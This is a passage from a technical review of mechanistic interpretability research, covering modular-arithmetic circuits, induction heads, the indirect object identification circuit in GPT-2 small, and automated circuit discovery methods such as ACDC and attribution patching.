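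Frequencies compete within each neuron, but the whole network can still use many of them because different frequencies can win in different neurons. He and colleagues trained a 512-neuron network on all pairs modulo 23, and it used all 11 available frequencies. Their idealised calculation for such a network, which replaces ReLU with squaring, gives a high score at $a+b$ and false peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. The false peaks come from a squared version of the pizza algorithm's distance factor.

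### Multiplication looks dense in the wrong basis

A network that uses few frequencies can appear to use all of them. Earlier researchers examined transformers that multiply modulo a prime and reported waves at every frequency, with no sparse structure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this result to the choice of Fourier transform.

Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 appears once. The exponent of a number is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying 3 by 5 means adding their exponents, 1 and 5, to get 6. The powers repeat every 6 steps, so an exponent of 6 is equivalent to 0, and the answer is $3^0 = 1$. This is correct because $3 \times 5 = 15$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. A network can therefore multiply by placing each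 nonzero number on a circle according to its exponent and then adding angles as before. A wave that is smooth in the exponent looks irregular when plotted against the numbers in their usual order.

Nguyen trained the same type of transformer as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113 and analysed its weights in both the usual order and order of exponent. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates, was 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 in order of exponent. Four frequencies stood out in order of exponent, and none did in the usual order. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency in order of exponent, compared with none in the usual order. Both measurements are of the same network, so a dense spectrum may only show that the analyst has chosen the wrong basis.

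The evidence that the network depends on these four frequencies is weaker than for addition, because Nguyen reports spectra and activation patterns but no ablations. The pattern also appeared at ten primes, with four to seven strong frequencies at each. For the prime 113, it occurred in about 80% of training runs, and the other runs remain unexplained.

### Learning rules change the size of the circuit

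Training can also change how many parts a circuit uses without changing the basic method. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They compared different learning rules, meaning the method that assigns each neuron a learning signal together with the optimiser that turns these signals into weight changes. To measure the size of a circuit, they took the norm $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights in the first layer and calculated an effective number of neurons:

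$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This equals 256 if all the norms are the same and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight.

With Adam, a standard optimiser, the effective number was about 154. It rose to 254 when Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron received one of equal size, without changing its direction. The number was lower before because their version of Adam added weight decay to the learning signal before rescaling the result, so in neurons with weak signals the decay dominated and the weights shrank. Two controls support this explanation. Adjusting only the decay for each neuron spread the circuit just as widely, while equalising the signals but keeping each neuron's ratio of signal to decay left it concentrated.

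| | Adam | Adam with equalised signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Test accuracy with only the six strongest frequencies | 86% | 69% |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs of further training to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

The concentrated circuit is easier to prune and adapts faster than the distributed one, largely because it leaves some neurons nearly unused, but it tolerates random damage less well.

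The number of frequencies a network needs also varies with the training method. Sager and colleagues kept only the strongest input frequencies and counted how many were necessary to recover 95% of the full test accuracy. Networks trained with Adam needed 6.7 of the 15 available on average, while those trained by deep feedback control needed 9.3. In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the output towards its target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity.

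All these networks appear to add angles, and none showed the dependence on $a-b$ that identifies the pizza algorithm. But the clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits with Adam, 42% with equalised signals and 90% with deep feedback control, compared with 95% in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. With Adam and with equalised signals, the fitted formula alone still gave the correct answer to every test question, so the method these networks share is good enough for the task, even though it leaves much of their output unexplained.

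The effect on circuit size depends on details of the optimiser. In a transformer trained with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the circuit was already widely spread when the layer normalisation parameters had no decay. Sager and colleagues saw the same dependence in a language model with 30 million weights. When they used Adam and added the decay to the gradient, 24% of the model's MLP neurons ended up nearly unused, compared with 0.9% under AdamW. A small neuron count in a trained model may therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the task.

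## Induction heads: a two-step copying circuit

The modular addition circuits come from networks that only do modular addition. In models trained on ordinary text, the most studied circuit is the one behind induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B after the next A. Near the start of the first Harry Potter book, for example, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice, so an induction head predicts "Dursley" after the third "Mrs", although the book continues with "Potter". The rule works for any A and B, including random pairs of tokens, so it isn't a memorised list of common phrases. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found such heads in models with as few as two layers and as many as 13 billion parameters. They proposed that induction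 heads are the main way language models learn from their prompts, but later experiments have made this doubtful.

### Why the circuit needs two layers

The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The later one, the induction head, compares the current token with these copied predecessors, attends to the position where they match, and raises the logit of the token at that position.

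Take the sequence A B C A, and suppose that a match adds 5 to the attention score and nothing else affects it. At the second A, the induction head then attends as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Predecessor copied there | none | A | B | C |
| Score for matching the current A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

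A single layer can't do this. An attention score depends only on the streams at the two positions, and before any head has written to the stream, the position of B holds no information about A. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models without MLPs rely instead on skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind". Many of these copy an earlier token to places where it often fits, regardless of what came before it the first time. Skip-trigrams also cause characteristic errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because the part of the head that determines which tokens it attends to is separate from the part that determines what it outputs.

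### Reading the circuit from the weights

Two attention heads compose when the later head uses the earlier head's output. This is called Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether that output affects the later head's queries, keys or values. The kind of induction head described above uses K-composition, because the previous-token head changes its keys.

In a model without MLPs, the match is visible in a product of weight matrices. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of token $a$, and let $a_t$ be the token at position $t$. If the previous-token head attends only to the preceding position, it contributes this term to the induction head's attention score from position $t$ to position $s$:

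$$e_{a_t}^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \, e_{a_{s-1}}$$

Calculating the middle part for every pair of tokens gives a table of how strongly each current token directs attention to each possible predecessor. For an induction head, the diagonal entries, where the two tokens are the same, should be large. A second table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, gives how much attending to each token changes the logit of every token. Its diagonal entries should also be large, because the head copies what it attends to.

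With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the tables by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For every induction head in the two-layer model they analysed, both tables were strongly biased towards positive eigenvalues. This bias is good evidence of matching and copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

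They also measured composition directly, by comparing the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the separate matrices. A software bug caused an error in the original figure showing these measurements, which they later corrected. They also ran a behavioural test that doesn't depend on those measurements. On random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads attended to the positions that the theory predicts.

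Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a stricter test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule in similar two-layer models. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing that head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there was no match, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

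### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training, including small models with one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and a larger series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They couldn't read the circuit from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by two properties on repeated random sequences. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention a head gives to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

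In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The loss curve has a visible bump in the same period, because the loss briefly falls faster instead of levelling off. The models also became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it as

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Oddly, it then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in models of all sizes. Large models predict better throughout the text, but they gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens.

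To go beyond this coincidence in timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at position $j$ with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. The mixing lets a head match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This suggests that induction is the minimum a transformer needs for the improvement, but other mechanisms could contribute in larger models.

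### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. When Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads in small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because, apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a sum of one term from each head and one that depends only on the current token. In models with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt neurons that depend on its usual output. The researchers therefore considered their ablations of small models with MLPs strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but weaker evidence that they account for most of it.

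"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" included no ablations for its series of models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For these models, its case rested mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing together during training, with only about 15 saved copies of each model to compare. The paper acknowledges that the bump in the training loss might mark the point at which models learn to compose heads in general, with induction heads as only one result.

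Olsson and colleagues also gave examples of induction heads doing more than literal copying. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the next word to translate in an English, French or German version of the same sentence. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the prefix-matching test on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same circuit performs a fuzzy match when earlier layers supply more abstract features, but they didn't trace the connections that would do this.

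Later ablations in models with MLPs gave mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. But removing one head can understate the importance of the group if other heads do the same job. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models that were predicting synthetic token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped severely at 3 billion, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

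### Function vector heads

These tests mostly concern repeated patterns, but "in-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, the answer to "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which the model can't copy because it isn't in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry information about the task itself. Adding the outputs of these heads gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task without useful examples. To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts for a task, insert that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

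Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each measure barely overlapped, but function vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, so removing the best induction heads may also remove some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two effects was small in the 70-million-parameter model and widened with model size.

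Olsson and colleagues measured the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500 ($L_{50} - L_{500}$). On that measure, the order reversed in models above 345 million parameters, and induction heads mattered more than function vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) helps explain why. Removing function vector heads hurt predictions early in the text, and the damage then stayed roughly level, whereas the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. If an ablation adds 0.3 nats to the loss at both tokens, the difference stays the same, even if the model relied heavily on those heads.

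The balance also depends on how a model is built. The same study found that induction heads mattered more for few-shot tasks in models that gained layers during training or reused the same layers several times than in an ordinary baseline.

### Training without a reward for copying

Induction heads might still be necessary during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads start as induction heads and turn into function vector heads, but never the reverse. They suggested that learning induction helps models develop function vector heads.

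Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing most of the incentive to copy. They trained two models, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same text. For one model, they left out the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data.

| | Ordinary training | No loss on repeated pairs |
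|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 80%, of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model was trained with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences as well as the ordinary model did, so the loss of copying wasn't simply due to having fewer tokens to learn from. Function vector heads still formed in the model with little copying, and few-shot ability appeared at about the same time as in the ordinary model.

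This is better evidence about cause than timing alone, and it suggests that few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden formation of many induction heads. The weak copying that remained may still have contributed. The main comparison used only one run of each kind, although a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

The experiment also suggests that the bump is so visible because copying helps with almost a third of the tokens. When Şahin and colleagues calculated $L_{50} - L_{500}$ only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump.

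Even if copying isn't the source of few-shot learning, it could interfere with it. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts that define made-up word endings and ask for a combination that isn't among the examples. Six models strongly preferred to copy an ending from the closest example, and eight strongly preferred the correct form. Size didn't determine which models copied, since Pythia-12B did while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. In a model with 360 million parameters, Yang and colleagues penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until the heads almost stopped attending to the copied ending, but the model still never produced the correct form.

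### The same pattern with different wiring

Across model sizes, some heads attend to the token that followed the current token last time and make it more likely. This shared behavior doesn't establish that the wiring is the same. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous A and copies its position to the current token. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the query instead of the key. Both versions would get the same prefix-matching score.

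The number and location of induction heads also vary with architecture. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed vector. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12, whereas those in standard transformers are usually spread over several layers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a separate module for copying. These models formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

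Some regularities are visible in the weights of larger models too. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) calculated how strongly each head's attention depends on position in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The strongest induction heads always depended only weakly on position, as expected of heads that match content. Many other heads did too, so this measure alone can't identify the circuit.

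A head can have the induction attention pattern without copying the token it attends to. In the Mary-and-John circuit of GPT-2 small, induction heads help detect the repeated name instead of predicting it. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that matched prefixes but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little incentive to copy, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores worked against the correct token, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

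## Indirect object identification: a circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification because the word that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose this task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In sentences built from 15 templates and 100 first names, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between them but not why it predicts a name at all.

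*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) found that a one-layer model with a single attention head could not solve a simplified version of the task. The head copied names but attended to both about equally, so the model gave each a probability of about 0.5. In GPT-2 small, some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one.

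### Path patching

Replacing a head's output shows its total effect, including any effect it has through later heads. To find out which heads influence which, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. It requires a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of chosen later heads. It also requires two sentences: the original, and one from the same template with three different names, so that no name repeats. The method runs the model four times:

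1. Run the three-name sentence and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence and store every head's output.
3. Run the original again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from step 2, and let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

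Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route through a third head, so any change at the receiver must come from the sender, either directly or through MLPs.

The search started at the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. Wang and colleagues then made the queries of the first three heads the receiver, since queries help determine which tokens a head attends to, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. By patching into the values and keys of those four, they found heads in layers 0 to 6. At each stage, they studied the new heads' attention patterns before choosing the next receiver.

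### The 26 heads

| Role | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
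| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

In the example sentence, the previous-token heads first copy information about "John" to the position of "went". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went" because the word before it is also "John". Both write information about where the first "John" is. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" (average weight 0.51) and copy this information into the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and raise its logit. Without input from the S-inhibition heads, they attend more to the first "John".

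To check that name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied each head's output-value map to the residual stream at a name and converted the result to logits. For name movers, the name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

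The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name to avoid or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, which gave the following logit differences:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Two names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

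The results are close to $2.31P + 0.99N$, where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $N$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, so the circuit works largely by passing on where the name is. Lengthening the start of the sentence made almost no difference, so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two Johns.

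### How the circuit did on its tests

A reduced version with 13 heads, which omits the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker detectors, was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Its score differed from the model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But the 26-head circuit was more complete. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, from both the circuit and the model, the 26-head circuit's score stayed close to the model's, while the 13-head version's did not.

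A more demanding search then found failures in both circuits. It added heads to the removed set one at a time, each time choosing the head that most widened the gap between circuit and model. The gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. One such set contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, which doesn't obviously explain what the circuit is missing.

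In the minimality test, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56 for some choice of other heads to remove first. The effects varied widely. With the other two duplicate-token heads already gone, removing head 0.1 lowered the score from 1.90 to 0.60, while removing the weakest backup heads changed it by only 0.04. The criterion also counts changes in the wrong direction. Removing the third name mover after heads 9.9 and 10.0 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

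The circuit's 87% faithfulness score also applies to only one form of ablation. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes, which leaves all connections between the 26 heads intact. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured 96% faithfulness with mean ablation and 64% when the replacement values came from individual three-name sentences.

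### Backup heads and single ablations

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the model without those heads, other heads had become the main direct contributors. They labelled eight of these as backup name movers, using an arbitrary effect-size cut-off of 2%. Only four behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends more to the second.

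This makes single ablations hard to interpret. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit difference, and removing it makes later heads add 1.5 more. The ablation shows a drop of only 0.5, a quarter of what the head was contributing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this effect for individual heads across model sizes and families, although the repair was usually incomplete. Wang and colleagues suspected that it was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

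The negative heads are part of the explanation. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), head 10.7 lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict if that token also appears in the text. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so 10.7 has less to suppress and the logit difference partly recovers. This mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's overall effect and 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

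Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this idea to many components. Instead of only removing a signal, they vary its strength $\lambda$, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For example, a head with $E = 1 - 2\lambda$ contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. In an ablation, this looks like a backup switching on, even though the head follows the same rule in both cases. If a head really switched on, its contribution would stay flat and then rise as the signal weakened. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false, lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well. In the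 name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative $\gamma$. "Backup" may therefore be a misleading name for some of these heads, though the other three remain unexplained.

### The same heads in a different task

A circuit for one sentence type would be more useful if its parts also worked in other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether they do in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Their prompts list objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then ask for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium and first found a similar name circuit there. One difference was that the negative head in GPT-2 medium lowers the repeated name's score, which helps the model.

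Path patching identified 32 heads across the two tasks, 25 of them (78%) in both. In both tasks, many of the same heads detect repetition and copy the answer. In the colour task, however, three heads that carry information from the question replace the three inhibition heads and the negative head. When Merullo and colleagues stopped those three from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about chance for three colours.

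They then forced the inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the name movers attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition and copying works on other kinds of words. It doesn't show that GPT-2 medium uses that connection for colours on its own, since the researchers specified which answers were wrong. Without this intervention, the inhibition heads slightly hurt performance.

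The 78% overlap may not mean that the tasks share an algorithm. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five newer models, using heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Even arithmetic and science questions shared many components, so a shared component may just be one that every task needs.

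This objection applies only partly to the colour task. In the one Llama model that Li and Subramani examined for overlap, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, whereas Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads for their 78%. Merullo and colleagues also found much less overlap with other tasks. Only 3 of the 18 components for choosing a later year, and 4 of the 16 for naming a capital city, also belonged to the name circuit. But they didn't measure how much removing one task's circuit impaired performance on another, so there is better evidence that the model reuses the copying heads than that it reuses a whole procedure.

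Larger models may also reuse fewer heads across tasks. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were shared between the tasks in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads that mattered for names still copied words in the colour task, so heads can play similar roles in both tasks even when different heads matter most in each.

### What the circuit leaves out

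The circuit consists of attention heads, but it runs with all the MLPs intact. Wang and colleagues found that removing the first MLP reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing any other single MLP had little effect, but removing all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. What the MLPs compute for this task is unknown. Wang and colleagues also did not work out from the weights how the duplicate-token heads detect a match, how the induction heads produce a position signal, or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

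Sentences outside the template show another gap. If "Mary was happy" comes between the two clauses, both names occur twice and the simple rule has no answer. Wang and colleagues used such sentences to trick the model, which then preferred "John" 23% of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the circuit on them, and measured these logit differences:

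| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better than the model because the test isolates it with mean ablation, which cuts the paths from the extra "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John". When Nainani and colleagues restored ten edges from the second "Mary", the circuit's score fell to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. They needed no new heads, which suggests that the 26 heads generalise better than the rule that describes them. It is only partly clear how the model decides which repeated name to suppress. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2 attends more to whichever name comes first.

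The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes on ordinary sentences. Using mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit made the same choice as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Errors are rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so they barely affect an average score. Adding 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position, raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one error they traced, the added nodes changed the keys at the correct name, so that a name mover copied the name less and a negative name mover suppressed it more.

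## Automated circuit search and whether its answer is unique

Wang and colleagues found the Mary-and-John circuit by hand, choosing a new receiver for path patching at each stage. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide such work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide what counts as a node, and patch repeatedly until only the connections that matter are left. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step. An automated search returns a list of edges or nodes, but a researcher still has to work out what they do.

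Like activation patching, most of these methods need a clean and a corrupted version of each prompt. To remove an edge, they pass the sender's corrupted activation to the receiving node only, as in path patching.

### A second test case: greater-than

Besides the Mary-and-John task, most studies of automated search use the greater-than task. GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 41. The metric is the total probability of 42 through 99 minus that of 00 through 41. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so any number from 02 up is a valid continuation.

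Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a circuit for this task by hand in 2023. Conmy and colleagues describe it as one in which attention heads and other early components pick up the start year, and MLPs in late layers raise the logits of larger numbers. MLPs therefore perform the central step, whereas the Mary-and-John circuit consists of attention heads. The circuit also seems to work on similar tasks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) searched for circuits on two variants, price ranges and rising sequences of numbers, and found that each circuit performed well on the other variants' prompts.

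### Deleting edges one at a time

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards:

1. Take the next node, beginning at the output and moving towards the input.
2. Remove one of its incoming edges and measure how much further the predictions move from the full model's.
3. If they move by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
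4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then return to step 1.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph and $e$ is the edge under test, ACDC deletes $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

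Here is an example with two edges, A and B, that lead to the output. Their strengths $a$ and $b$ are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is

$$M = 3\left(1-(1-a)^2\right) + b$$

On the clean prompt, $M = 4$. Removing A lowers $M$ by 3, and removing B lowers it by 1. If ACDC measures the drop in $M$, it deletes B and keeps A at a threshold of 2, and keeps both at a threshold of 0.5.

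On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Other results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are therefore known. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced them with zeros.

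ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer. In the Mary-and-John circuit, removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a search that keeps only the parts whose removal lowers the logit difference will discard it. Using the KL divergence instead helped only at very small thresholds.

The algorithm is slow because it needs a forward pass for every edge. That is about 32,500 passes for GPT-2 small, each covering the whole set of prompts.

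### Scoring every edge at once

A backward pass through a network calculates the gradient of the output with respect to every activation, meaning how fast the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

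$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted activations and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are. The circuit then consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

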